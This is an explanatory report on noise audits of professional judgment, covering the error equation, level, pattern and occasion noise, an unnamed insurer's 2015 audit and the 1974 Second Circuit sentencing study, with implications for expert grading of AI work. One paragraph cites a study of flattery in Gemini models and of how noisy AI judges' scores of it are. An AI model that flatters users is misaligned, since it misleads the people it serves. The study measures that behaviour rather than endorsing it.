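# Noise audits of professional judgment in underwriting, sentencing and medicine, and what they imply for expert grading of AI work

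## What a noise audit is and what it measures

In a noise audit, many professionals independently judge the same cases so that a researcher can measure how much their judgments vary. Noise is the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The cases may be insurance risks, defendants awaiting sentence or tissue slides. An insurer, for example, treats its underwriters (the staff who price risks) as interchangeable, so a customer ought to get roughly the same price from any of them. The same problem arises when an AI developer pays doctors or lawyers to grade a model's work, because the grade may depend on the grader.

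The idea comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits, where researchers have long studied how reliably different raters score the same essay or patient. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors gave it its present name in a 2016 article in the Harvard Business Review. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the fuller vocabulary this report uses. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) traces part of that work to studies of jury awards that Sunstein and Kahneman began around 1995. Older terms persist in medicine. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of doctors' decisions and found noise in all of them, though none discussed it as such.

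### Noise and bias

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments", and he insists on the word "unwanted". If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but two film critics can disagree without either having made a mistake. Somebody therefore has to decide, before any measuring starts, that the professionals ought to agree, because statistics can't settle that question.

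Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of the errors around that average. In an exercise from the book, reprinted in Character Lab's *Noise*, one person produces both by trying to time five laps of exactly 10 seconds on a phone's stopwatch without looking. Suppose the laps come out at 9.1, 9.6, 9.3, 9.9 and 9.6 seconds. Their average is 9.5, so the bias is −0.5 seconds. The noise is their standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean), which is about 0.28 seconds.

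The two combine in what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the laps, the errors are −0.9, −0.4, −0.7, −0.1 and −0.4 seconds, and their squares average 0.326. Bias squared is 0.25 and noise squared is 0.076, which also add up to 0.326. The identity always holds because each error is the bias plus a remainder, and the remainders average zero by construction, so the cross-terms drop out of the average of the squared errors. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the equation "completely trivial" but also extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias, which everyone already takes seriously. Slides from the National Academies illustrate this with two sets of estimates, one with a bias of 3.16 and no noise, the other with a noise of 3.16 and no bias. Both have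 a mean squared error of 10.

Noise can cost an insurer money even though high and low judgments cancel in an average, because the insurer sells each policy at its own price. The trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of two underwriters who might price the same risk at $9,500 and $16,700 a year. With the low quote, the insurer may win business that loses money, and with the high one, it may lose a good customer to a competitor.

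Because the equation squares errors, it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, and it counts one error of 10 as heavily as a hundred errors of 1. Mean squared error is a poor guide to harm when mistakes in one direction do far more damage, as in estimating the load a bridge can bear. In such cases, equal amounts of bias and noise can't be assumed to be equally harmful.

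A psychological bias can produce noise instead of statistical bias. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) point out in *Precision in the Face of Noise* that a psychological tendency everyone shares shifts their judgments the same way, while one that varies from person to person spreads them apart. For example, project managers' schedules are biased if all the managers are optimists, but noisy if half are optimists and half are worriers.

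### Why noise can be measured without the right answer

Computing noise requires only the judgments, because noise is their distance from their own average, while computing bias also requires knowing the truth. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of friends shooting at a target. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye, and another's cluster just as tightly well off to one side. Without the bull's-eye, you could still see how tightly each team shot, but not which team was accurate.

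That is why audits are possible in professions where the truth arrives late or never. An underwriter may wait years to learn what a policy cost. A sentencing judge never learns the correct number of years, because there isn't one. In a passage quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023), the book concedes that the error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments of this kind, since they have no true value. Noise among sentencing judges can still be measured, but the case against it rests on the unfairness of giving defendants different sentences for the same conduct, not on accuracy.

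Because a noise audit does not compare judgments with a correct answer, it cannot detect an error everyone makes, and low noise is not evidence of accuracy. If every underwriter in a company prices flood risk 30% too low, their quotes will agree perfectly and the audit will measure zero noise.

### The standard design

In the standard design, every professional judges every case alone. The auditors write realistic cases, give each participant the same files, and record the judgments on a scale the participants already use at work, such as a premium, a prison term or a diagnosis. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarises the book's instructions, starts with a project team that includes experts in the subject. The team needs experts because professionals who find a case unrealistic or ambiguous will disagree about how to read the file instead of how to judge the risk.

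Sibony described a small example to McKinsey Quarterly. Senior managers at an investment firm gave their analysts one company's profit-and-loss and cash-flow statements and asked each to value the company. The analysts were supposed to apply the same methods, but any two valuations differed by 44% on average. The firm's leaders had not known the variation was so large.

Identical files matter because light sentences in ordinary records could reflect either a lenient judge or a run of minor offenders. Random assignment solves part of that problem. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Wherever you look at human judgements, you are likely to find noise*, cite a study of American asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Chance differences between the judges' cases can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. But each applicant met only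 one judge, so such records can't be used to find out whether two judges with the same admission rate would have admitted the same people. That requires several judges to assess the same case.

Independence is just as necessary. Sibony says that three colleagues who each write down an inflation forecast will give very different answers, but if the boss speaks first, the others will drift towards the boss's number. Kahneman adds that case conferences, where professionals meet to discuss a file, would make ideal audits if everyone recorded a judgment before the discussion. Usually one person prepares the case and the rest settle on that person's view, so their agreement is partly a result of the meeting.

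### Level noise and pattern noise

System noise is the total variation between professionals judging the same case, expressed as a standard deviation. When everyone has judged everything, an auditor can split it in two. Level noise comes from some professionals being harsher or higher on average than others. Pattern noise comes from professionals ranking or weighing particular cases differently. Wahid and colleagues translate the terms for doctors who plan radiotherapy: one oncologist habitually draws larger outlines around tumours than a colleague does (level), and the two also diverge in how they respond to particular types of tumour (pattern). The squares add:

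system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Take three underwriters who each price the same three risks, in thousands of dollars.

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Underwriter's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Underwriter B | 14 | 18 | 40 | 24 |
| Underwriter C | 6 | 22 | 38 | 22 |
| Average for the risk | 10 | 20 | 36 | 22 |

To calculate system noise, we first subtract the average price for each risk from each underwriter's price for it, because real differences between risks are not noise. In thousands of dollars, this leaves 0, 0 and −6 for Underwriter A, +4, −2 and +4 for B, and −4, +2 and +2 for C. The squares of these nine numbers sum to 96 and average 10.67. The square root is 3.27, so system noise is about $3,270.

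Level noise depends only on the right-hand column. A is 2 below the overall average of 22, B is 2 above it, and C matches it. The squared differences are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67. The square root of that is 1.63, so level noise is about $1,630.

Subtracting each underwriter's own level from each cell leaves the pattern, which is +2, +2 and −4 for A, +2, −4 and +2 for B, and −4, +2 and +2 for C. These values sum to zero across every row and column. Their squares total 72 and average 8, which gives a pattern noise of about $2,830. The variances add up (2.67 + 8 = 10.67), but the standard deviations don't, since $1,630 and $2,830 make $4,460, not $3,270. Adding standard deviations is a common mistake in reading audit results.

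Three quarters of the variance here is pattern noise, which a manager looking only at averages would miss. Underwriter C's average premium equals the company's, yet C charges 6 for a risk that colleagues price at 10 and 14. B charges the most of the three on average but the least for the second risk. Telling B to lower every premium by 2 would correct B's average but leave this pattern unchanged.

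All of this can be calculated without knowing the correct prices. Suppose the claims later show that the right prices were 12, 22 and 38. The underwriters' average price for each risk was then 2 too low, so bias squared is 4 and mean squared error is 4 + 10.67 = 14.67. If the right prices were instead 20, 30 and 46, the bias would be −10 and the mean squared error 110.67, but the noise would still be 10.67.

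Dividing by nine treats the three underwriters as the whole staff. An auditor who wants to generalise from them to a larger staff should count one fewer underwriter for each risk and divide by six, which raises the system variance from 10.67 to 16. The evidence for level noise then disappears, because with this much pattern noise, three equally severe underwriters who priced only three risks would typically have averages at least this far apart. An audit with few cases gives little evidence about which underwriters are harsher.

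Level noise can also come from the response scale rather than from differences of opinion. Sunstein reports that in the jury studies, people largely agreed when they rated their outrage at a defendant's conduct from zero to six. But when they set punitive damages in dollars, their answers varied widely, and juries that shared a rating of four might award $500,000 or $10 million. A dollar scale has no upper end and no marked points, so each person has to decide how to convert outrage into dollars. The same people judging the same cases can therefore look noisy or consistent depending on the scale the auditor uses.

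### Occasion noise

One person may also judge the same case differently on different days because of fatigue, mood or the previous case. This is called occasion noise, and an ordinary audit counts it as part of pattern noise. Underwriter A's −4 on the third risk may reflect a settled view that such risks are safe, or just a hurried afternoon. Because each underwriter priced each risk only once, there is no way to calculate which.

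Only repetition can separate occasion variance from stable differences between people. If the same professionals price the same risks twice, the occasion variance is half the average squared gap between a person's two answers. In an audit large enough to make sampling error negligible, a pattern variance of 8 and an average squared gap of 4 would mean an occasion variance of 2, and stable differences between people would account for the other 6.

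It is hard to have professionals judge the same case twice independently, because they remember it. According to the book, as quoted by Hai-Jew, people who recognize a problem repeat their earlier answer to save effort and stay consistent. Auditors have to wait before repeating a case or disguise it, or the audit will understate occasion noise. Researchers who have managed this have found large differences. Software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average, according to Kahneman and colleagues. In 12 of 19 test cases, surgeons' opinions on whether to operate reversed at least 20% of the time, according to a survey by Rutkow and colleagues that Dlugos and colleagues summarise.

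It is easy to measure how much an AI judge's scores vary when it scores the same response again, because a model has no memory of its previous answer unless someone supplies it. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, had three AI judges from different laboratories score each of 1,200 responses three times. About a third of the variation in scores was noise, and 46% of that noise came from judges giving the same response different scores on different runs. That share can't be assumed to apply to human experts, but it suggests how much noise can go undetected when each judge scores a response only once.

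Papers on noise define its terms differently, which can seriously mislead a reader who moves between them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "bias" for every stable tendency of an evaluator, including what Kahneman and his co-authors call level noise and stable pattern noise, and uses "noise" only for occasion noise. Dlugos and colleagues at one point equate pattern noise with a single doctor's inconsistency over time, which contradicts the definitions in their own table. Two doctors who are each consistent over time can still produce a lot of pattern noise if they steadily disagree about which patients are sick.

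### Stating the result

Researchers report audits in several different units, and much of the confusion in comparing professions comes from that.

The relative difference is the gap between two judgments divided by their average. For the quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, the gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the relative difference is 55%, which is also the typical figure in the best-known insurance audit. Dividing the same gap by the lower quote would give 76%, and by the higher quote 43%. Measuring in dollars rather than proportions can also change which risk appears noisiest. In the table of three risks, the standard deviation is largest for the third ($4,320, against $3,270 for the first), but the average relative difference is far larger for the first (54%, against 19% for the third).

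If judgments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average gap between two independent judgments is 1.13 times the standard deviation, and the median gap is 0.95 times. For example, if prices for a risk have a standard deviation of $1,000, two underwriters will differ by $1,130 on average, and half of all pairs will differ by less than $950. By the same conversion, the investment analysts' average gap of 44% suggests a standard deviation of about 39% of the typical valuation. This estimate is rough because valuations and premiums, unlike a normal distribution, tend to have a long upper tail.

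An audit of verdicts such as "operate" or "don't operate" needs an agreement rate, which is the share of pairs of professionals who give the same verdict on the same case. If seven of ten doctors recommend surgery and three don't, 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree on operating and 3 agree on not operating, so the agreement rate is 24 / 45 = 53%. Even with a 70% majority for surgery, two doctors picked at random from this group would agree only slightly more often than the 50% expected if each flipped a coin.

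Kappa corrects agreement for chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the formula as observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. With 80% observed and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Chance agreement is hard to determine. A fair coin gives 50%, but if two doctors each recommend surgery for 90% of patients, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same observed 80% would give a kappa of −0.11.

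Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.027. Nearly every answer was the same, so chance would have produced almost as much agreement, and the item barely tested whether the raters could tell cases apart. Readers of an audit therefore need both numbers.

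Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between cases, from 0 to 1. In the table, the average prices for the three risks have a variance of 114.67, and adding the system variance of 10.67 gives a total of 125.33, so reliability is 114.67 / 125.33 = 0.91. It is this high only because the risks differ so much from one another. If their average prices had been 20, 21 and 22, the same underwriters with the same noise would have had a reliability of 0.06. Reliability depends on the cases as well as the judges, so a figure from one set of cases does not apply to another.

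Statisticians usually estimate it as an intraclass correlation, which comes in versions that treat level noise differently. Imagine two graders who rank every essay identically, one always ten points above the other. A "consistency" version ignores the ten points and returns a perfect 1, while an "absolute agreement" version counts them as error. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency figure well above the agreement figure reveals systematic differences between raters. (They call those differences "bias"; here they are level noise.)

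Experts' ratings can have very low reliability. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 scientists gave to published biomedical papers on a three-point scale. Differences between the papers accounted for 18% of the variation, so a single rating had a reliability of 0.18. Differences in the scientists' overall severity accounted for 26%. In a more elaborate model, where each scientist can weigh a paper's attributes differently, the scientists account for 61% of the variation and the papers and journals for 7%. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 42% of total variation that the same model reportedly explains.

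The paper describes its method as a noise audit, but it lacks the standard design. The 239,521 ratings cover 193,128 papers, so most papers had a single rater, and the scientists chose which papers to rate. Some of the apparent differences in severity between raters may therefore reflect what they chose to read. Every paper had also been good enough for an expert to recommend, and a narrow range of quality lowers reliability however careful the raters are.

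## Insurance underwriters and claims adjusters pricing the same files

The best-known noise audit took place in 2015 at a large insurance company that the researchers have never named. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the audit in *Noise*, and two of them had ties to a consulting firm the company had hired. The company's executives were considering an effort to make their staff's financial judgments more consistent. According to the book, they accepted that some inconsistency was inevitable but doubted there was enough to matter, and they agreed to an experiment to find out.

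The underwriters who took part specialised in financial risks, such as a bank's losses from fraud or rogue trading, and set a premium for each. The claims adjusters estimated what a claim would eventually cost the company, for instance when a worker loses the use of his right hand in an industrial accident. The law requires the company to set that sum aside, and the same adjuster then negotiates with the worker's representative. In both jobs a new case goes to whoever is free, so it is a matter of chance whose judgment the customer or claimant gets.

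### How many files each person judged

Managers wrote the files to resemble the risks and claims their staff handled every day. Each employee got half a day away from normal work to study a few files alone and put a dollar amount on each. Nobody told them that the study was about differences in their judgments. In their 2016 Harvard Business Review article, Kahneman, Andrew Rosenfield, Linnea Gandhi and Tom Blaser add that everyone did the exercise on the same day so that word of it couldn't spread.

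The book's two descriptions of the files don't quite match. In the main text, each group had five files and each employee judged two or three of them. In an endnote, the underwriters had four files and the adjusters six, with 86 judgments from 48 underwriters and 113 from 68 adjusters. Those totals average about 1.8 judgments per underwriter and 1.7 per adjuster, so at least 10 underwriters and 23 adjusters must have contributed only one. The book doesn't explain the missing judgments. Each underwriting file averaged about 21 quotes, not the 50 that Kahneman mentioned in a 2018 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist.

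The audit can measure system noise but has too few judgments per person to divide it into level noise and pattern noise. Two underwriters may price one policy differently because one of them charges more for everything, which would be level noise. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of the book, cites the underwriters' different prices for one policy as an example of pattern noise.

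### What the executives expected and what the audit found

Before the audit, the researchers asked executives what relative difference they expected between two qualified employees judging the same file. Most guessed 10% or less. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later put similar questions to 828 chief executives and senior executives in a range of industries, and 10% was both the median and the most common answer.

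The median relative difference between pairs was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the adjusters, so half of the pairs in each group differed by more. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by 55%, while quotes of $9,500 and $10,500 differ by 10%.

Other accounts often get these numbers wrong. Insurance Thought Leadership describes the 55% as the gap between the high and low prices, but it is the gap between the quotes of two underwriters picked at random. The gap between the highest and lowest of about 21 quotes would be far larger. In the interview with Cowen, Kahneman gave 50% for the underwriters and "like 58 percent" for the claims adjusters, which reverses the order in the book.

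### The ten decisions reported in 2016

The Harvard Business Review article came out five years before the book and gives different figures, for what it describes as two financial services organisations. In organisation A, about 70 professionals judged six cases. The average relative difference between their judgments, taken over every pair of employees, ranged from 34% to 62% across cases, with a mean of 48%. In organisation B, about 50 professionals judged four cases, and the same measure ranged from 46% to 70%, with a mean of 60%. These figures are averages, not medians.

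The book and the article probably describe the same audit, with the adjusters as organisation A and the underwriters as organisation B, rather than separate audits that confirm each other. The numbers of people and cases match, and the difference in percentages is about what we'd expect when the article reports means and the book reports medians. A common model for prices with a long upper tail is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the prices follow a bell curve. Under that model, each median in the book implies a mean very close to the one in the article.

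| | Claims adjusters / organisation A | Underwriters / organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the book | 68 | 48 |
| People, in the 2016 article | about 70 | about 50 |
| Files, in both | 6 | 4 |
| Median relative difference, in the book | 43% | 55% |
| Mean that this median implies | 49% | 61% |
| Mean relative difference, in the 2016 article | 48% | 60% |

The authors have not confirmed this, and "two organisations" is an odd way to describe two departments of one insurer. Still, counting the article and the book as independent evidence would be unwise.

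The article adds one finding that the book's chapter on the insurer leaves out. Among professionals with at least five years in the job, the average difference was 46% in organisation A and 62% in organisation B, almost the same as for everyone. Kahneman and his co-authors think this is because underwriters and adjusters rarely get the kind of fast, clear feedback a chess player gets after a bad move. Underwriters learn mostly from the comments of managers and colleagues. In the book, one underwriter says that as a newcomer she discussed 75% of her cases with her supervisor. After a few years she no longer needed to, but she had become more confident without checking whether her colleagues would have agreed with her.

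### From a median gap to a standard deviation

Comparing this audit with others requires converting the 55% into a standard deviation. If premiums for a risk were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 58% of the average premium (55 / 0.95). The same calculation gives 45% for the adjusters. Treating the 55% as a mean instead of a median would wrongly lower the underwriters' figure to 49%.

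If quotes are normally distributed around an average premium of $100,000, a standard deviation of 58% puts about two thirds of them between $42,000 and $158,000. The distribution can't be exactly normal, because about 4% of quotes would then be below zero. The lognormal model avoids this. With a median premium of $100,000, it puts two thirds of quotes between about $55,000 and $181,000, and the standard deviation rises to about 65% of the average. The highest of 21 quotes would typically be about nine times the lowest.

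How useful the underwriters' assessments are depends on how much the risks differ as well as on the noise, so the 55% alone doesn't support Kahneman's remark to Cowen that a result like this means they "were absolutely wasting their time." Suppose the typical premiums for four risks are $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. With the noise found in the audit, one underwriter's quotes would have a reliability of about 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, and would still separate the large risks from the small ones reasonably well. If the typical premiums were instead $90,000, $100,000, $110,000 and $120,000, reliability would be about 0.03, and Kahneman's remark would be fair. The typical premium for each file is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

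### Why high and low quotes don't cancel

Pricing errors that average out over thousands of policies can still cost an insurer money, because it sells each policy at a separate price. How much they cost depends on how customers behave.

Imagine 100 identical customers, each of whom will cost the insurer $9,000 in claims and expenses. The right price is $10,000, and a competitor offers $10,500. If every underwriter quotes $10,000, all the customers accept and the insurer makes a $100,000 profit. Now suppose half the underwriters quote $7,250 and the other half quote $12,750, a relative difference of 55%. The average quote is still $10,000, but the 50 customers with high quotes go to the competitor. The other 50 accept, and the insurer loses $1,750 on each, or $87,500 in total.

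If all 100 customers had accepted their quotes, the insurer would have earned exactly $100,000 despite the noise. The errors don't cancel because customers reject the high quotes and accept the low ones. Noise should therefore cost an insurer most where customers compare prices and least where they can't switch insurers. Even there, it is unfair to whoever pays $12,750. The Harvard Business Review article opens with a real case in which a longtime customer of a financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of the firm's offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

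Claims adjusters' high and low estimates can offset each other in the company's total reserves, the money it sets aside for claims. But their effects on settlements don't cancel out, because each estimate also becomes an unspoken target in the negotiation that follows. An adjuster who has set aside too much may be generous with weak claims, and one who has set aside too little may make such a low offer that the claimant's lawyer goes to court.

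### How far to trust the audit

Nobody outside the project can check the figures. The endnote that describes the audit gives the numbers of people and judgments but cites no paper or dataset. Gandhi's CV (2023), which runs to October of that year, lists the Harvard Business Review article under "other writing" but no journal article about the audit. One co-author's CV can't rule out publication elsewhere, but the data appear never to have been published. Readers therefore can't tell how the authors treated the missing judgments, whether a few extreme quotes account for much of the noise, or how much the results differed between offices.

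The cost estimates are weaker still. One senior executive put the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both lost business and underpriced contracts. For the 2016 article, the researchers asked executives at one organisation what it would cost if the right figure for a case was $100,000 and an employee set $115,000 or $85,000. Their answers, added up over a year's cases, came to billions of dollars. The audit had no correct prices to compare the quotes with, so both totals depend on executives' judgment rather than observed losses. Executives had just underestimated the noise by a factor of about five.

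The people involved also had reasons to welcome a high estimate of noise, since a consulting firm gains when a client discovers an expensive problem, and this client was already thinking about paying to fix it. This is no reason to suspect the figures, which the executives accepted without questioning the audit's validity. But companies that agree to be audited may well be noisier than those that see no need for an audit.

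The risks were also unusual. Kahneman told Cowen that they were expensive cases, unlike car insurance. Insuring a bank against a rogue trader leaves much more to an underwriter's discretion than insuring a car does, so the 55% figure shouldn't be applied to insurance in general.

It is less clear whether working alone on a written file exaggerated the noise. Experienced underwriters often do work alone, like the one who had stopped consulting her supervisor. But insurers commonly refer larger deals to a second underwriter, which could pull extreme quotes towards the middle before a customer sees them. In *So, you think you can underwrite?*, Alex Pui and Maura Feddersen point out that the way the first underwriter presents the case often sways the second. A referral may therefore pass on the first underwriter's error instead of correcting it.

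None of these weaknesses seems large enough to bring 55% down to 10%. An asset management firm whose managers had heard the insurance results ran a small audit with 42 experienced investors, and the median relative difference was 41%. (This is probably the firm whose 44% average difference Sibony described to McKinsey Quarterly.) The 41% figure comes from the same authors, however, and concerns a single stock.

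### Evidence from other insurers

The closest independent figure comes from Pui and Feddersen, an economist at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. They surveyed underwriters using cases that imitated real ones, and report that underwriters may expect an average colleague's price for the same case to differ from theirs by 27%, while the actual difference is as much as 79%. These underwriters expected more disagreement than the executives in the 2015 audit did, but still underestimated it by a factor of about three. Pui and Feddersen don't give the number of participants or say how they calculated the 79%, and "as much as" suggests that it may be a maximum. Their result supports the view that underwriters disagree more than they realise, but the 79% isn't directly comparable with the 55%.

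A better-documented study shows how experts with identical information can arrive at different numbers. For *Judgmental Topics In P&C Companies*, Lo, Patel and Calder sent four forecasting problems to staff at a global property and casualty insurer in 2013. They received 120 replies, 62 from underwriters and claims staff and 58 from analysts such as actuaries and risk managers. For each problem, respondents saw a short description, a table of annual figures and a chart, and estimated the most likely value in 2013. The figures included airline accidents, small Atlantic hurricanes and Australian inflation, but the descriptions were vague enough that specialists would gain little from knowing the subject. One series consisted of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

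Lo and his colleagues tested whether underwriters would make more optimistic forecasts than actuaries. They found no evidence of this in any of the four problems, but forecasts varied widely within both groups. The comments that accompanied about 40% of the answers help to explain why. Everyone forecast airline accidents from the same 20 numbers. Among those who commented on that problem, 51% saw a long decline and forecast 11.7 accidents on average. Another 34% thought a new pattern had begun around 2002 and forecast 15.3 on average. These averages are 27% apart.

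The random series produced a similar split, and its true mean was known to be 8.0%. About 21% of those who commented saw an upward trend, which was only chance, and forecast 12.1% on average. Another 54% saw no trend and forecast 8.5%. On hurricanes, the two main interpretations led to similar forecasts (8.5 and 7.5), and on inflation they made almost no difference.

These were forecasts, not premiums, and were made quickly, with a suggested limit of 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how much noise there is in underwriting. They do suggest where some of it comes from. An underwriter has to decide whether last year's losses were a fluke or the start of something new, and two competent people can defend opposite answers. Staff in the UK also gave significantly different forecasts from staff elsewhere on three of the four problems. Lo and colleagues suspect that people overestimate the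 kinds of event they hear about most, such as aviation losses in London. That can't explain the difference on the random series, one of the three, because it described no events that anyone could recall.

If underwriters disagree because they read the same evidence differently, teaching them a common way to read it should help. Maistry (2019), in *An examination of the effectiveness of a training programme*, tested this with 109 professional underwriters and 111 students. He interviewed underwriters to learn how experienced ones recognise and think through a case, and turned the results into practice cases, a method borrowed from medical training. He added simple rules for making decisions more deliberately. Participants judged sample cases before and after the course, and control groups took a different course.

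The combined training made decisions more accurate and consistent than in the control groups. The accuracy gain matters because teaching everyone the same rule can make people agree even if the rule is bad. The practice cases also let trainees see many decisions quickly, which years on the job apparently fail to do. But half of the participants were students, and gains on sample cases may not last once underwriters return to work. The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed *Noise* for Econlib, doubts that training is the best use of money. He argues that lenders would gain more from better data and from studying why borrowers default, and that computers could then take over loan underwriting.

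The last body of evidence comes from real transactions in the American life settlements market, where investors buy life insurance policies from the people insured, pay the remaining premiums and collect the payout when the insured person dies. A policy is worth more if that person is likely to die soon, so buyers rely on life expectancies estimated by specialist medical underwriting firms. These firms generally start with a standard table of death rates and multiply the rates by a number that reflects the person's health. They raise the number for smoking, for example, and lower it for an athletic lifestyle.

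Xu (2019), in *Dating Death*, compared life-expectancy estimates from the four main firms between 2011 and 2016 and found that they rarely agreed. No firm consistently gave the shortest estimates. A firm could give longer life expectancies than its competitors for one category of people and shorter ones for another, which resembles pattern noise with companies rather than individuals as the judges. However, this was not a noise audit, because the firms use different methods and death-rate tables, one relies mostly on an algorithm and the others on manual review, and the middlemen who arrange the sales choose which firms to ask.

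Those middlemen also turn noise into bias. They earn more when policies sell at high prices, so they have an incentive to obtain several estimates and show investors the shortest. Xu found signs that they do. If four firms are each right on average, but their estimates for each person vary independently with a standard deviation of one year, the shortest of the four will be about a year too short on average.

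This may help explain why the firms' own accuracy reports look so much better than investors' results. LSI, one of the four, reported that actual deaths in 2009 were 94% of the number expected. In the same year, the Life Bond fund, which relied on LSI's estimates, saw only 34% of the deaths it expected. Cherry-picking could explain the gap, but so could LSI's recalculation of its expected deaths using a newer method.

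## Fifty federal judges sentencing the same defendants, 1974

The insurer's data remain unpublished, but anyone can check the figures from an older audit of federal judges, because the researchers printed every sentence the judges gave. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment that the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont carried out on themselves. A committee of judges, lawyers and probation officers wanted to know how much a defendant's sentence depended on which judge he got. Partridge and Eldridge, of the Federal Judicial Center, a research body serving the federal courts, ran the experiment and analysed the results.

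Before November 1987, federal judges could consider almost any information when sentencing and didn't have to give reasons, as Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) explain in *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*. No higher court could review a sentence within the broad limits set by statute.

Starting in March 1974, the researchers sent each judge five presentence reports a week for six weeks. In a presentence report, a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's background for the sentencing judge. All 43 active judges took part, along with seven senior judges. They returned 1,442 responses to the 1,465 reports they received, roughly half a year's normal sentencing.

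The first 20 reports described real defendants, with names, places and dates changed. The researchers chose 20 types of crime, mostly common ones, and asked chief probation officers for cases that wouldn't strike a judge as unusual. No judge received the file of a defendant he had sentenced. Each of the last ten reports came in two versions, to test whether particular facts caused disagreement.

### How far apart the sentences were

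The table shows the range of sentences in three of the first 20 cases. The rows for the sixth most severe and sixth least severe sentences show the range without the five most extreme sentences at each end.

| | Extortionate lending and tax offences | Theft from an interstate shipment | Forged Treasury cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 7½ years | Up to 4 years in youth custody |
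| Sixth most severe | 15 years and $50,000 | 5 years | Up to 4 years in youth custody |
| Median | 10 years and $50,000 | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Sixth least severe | 5 years, 3 years' probation and $10,000 | 2 years | 2 years' probation |
| Least severe | 3 years | 4 years' probation | 1 year's probation |
| Sentences counted | 45 | 45 | 39 |

The defendant in the first column was a union official, over 40, with three earlier convictions. Thirteen judges gave him 15 years or more, and eight gave him five years or less. The prison terms averaged 10.5 years, with a standard deviation of about four years. The median relative difference between two judges' terms was 40%, equivalent to the gap between 10 years and 15.

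The judges unanimously chose prison in only four cases, including this one. In those four, the median relative difference between prison terms ranged from 33% for a man who sold heroin to 67% for one who filed false tax returns. The figures for the insurer's adjusters and underwriters, 43% and 55%, fall within that range.

In the other 16 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant. In 12 of them, the disagreement remained even after excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. One of the closest splits was over the forged cheque, where the defendant was under 22 and had a history of heroin addiction. Eighteen judges sent him to custody and 21 put him on probation, so two randomly chosen judges would have agreed 49% of the time. Across all 20 cases, two randomly chosen judges would have agreed on whether to imprison about 71% of the time, against 53%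 expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.37.

Parole reduced some of these differences. Partridge and Eldridge calculate that the defendant in the extortion case would have been eligible for release after one year under the shortest sentence, 3 years, and after six years and eight months under the longest, 20 years. But the parole board could do nothing for a defendant who went to prison when another judge would have given him probation.

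### Severe in one case, lenient in the next

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether a few judges who were harsh with everyone and a few who were lenient with everyone could explain the differences. They took the 13 cases with the most sentences and ranked the judges in each from 1 (most severe) to 50 (most lenient). Two judges were consistently severe and one was consistently lenient. The harshest had an average rank of 5.4 and never ranked lower than 11th.

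Almost every other judge's severity rank moved up and down from case to case. The judge who gave the union official the heaviest sentence, 20 years and a $65,000 fine, was the only one of 45 who didn't imprison the thief in the table's second column. That judge's average rank was 32, slightly on the lenient side. Twenty-nine judges had average ranks within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another.

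Most of the noise was therefore pattern noise. If each judge's rank varied at random from case to case, the judges' average ranks over 13 cases would have a standard deviation of about 4 places. The actual figure is about 6. Squaring these gives variances of 16 and 36, a difference of 20. The total variance of the ranks from 1 to 50 is 208, so by this rough estimate level noise accounts for about a tenth of the variation and pattern noise for the rest. Ranks ignore how many years separate two sentences, so the split could be different for prison terms, which a later survey of 208 judges measured.

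Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as differences between judges, not changes in one judge's mood. But each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so their results also include occasion noise. They suggest that every judge might have been able to explain his own sentences rationally and consistently, but the experiment couldn't test this.

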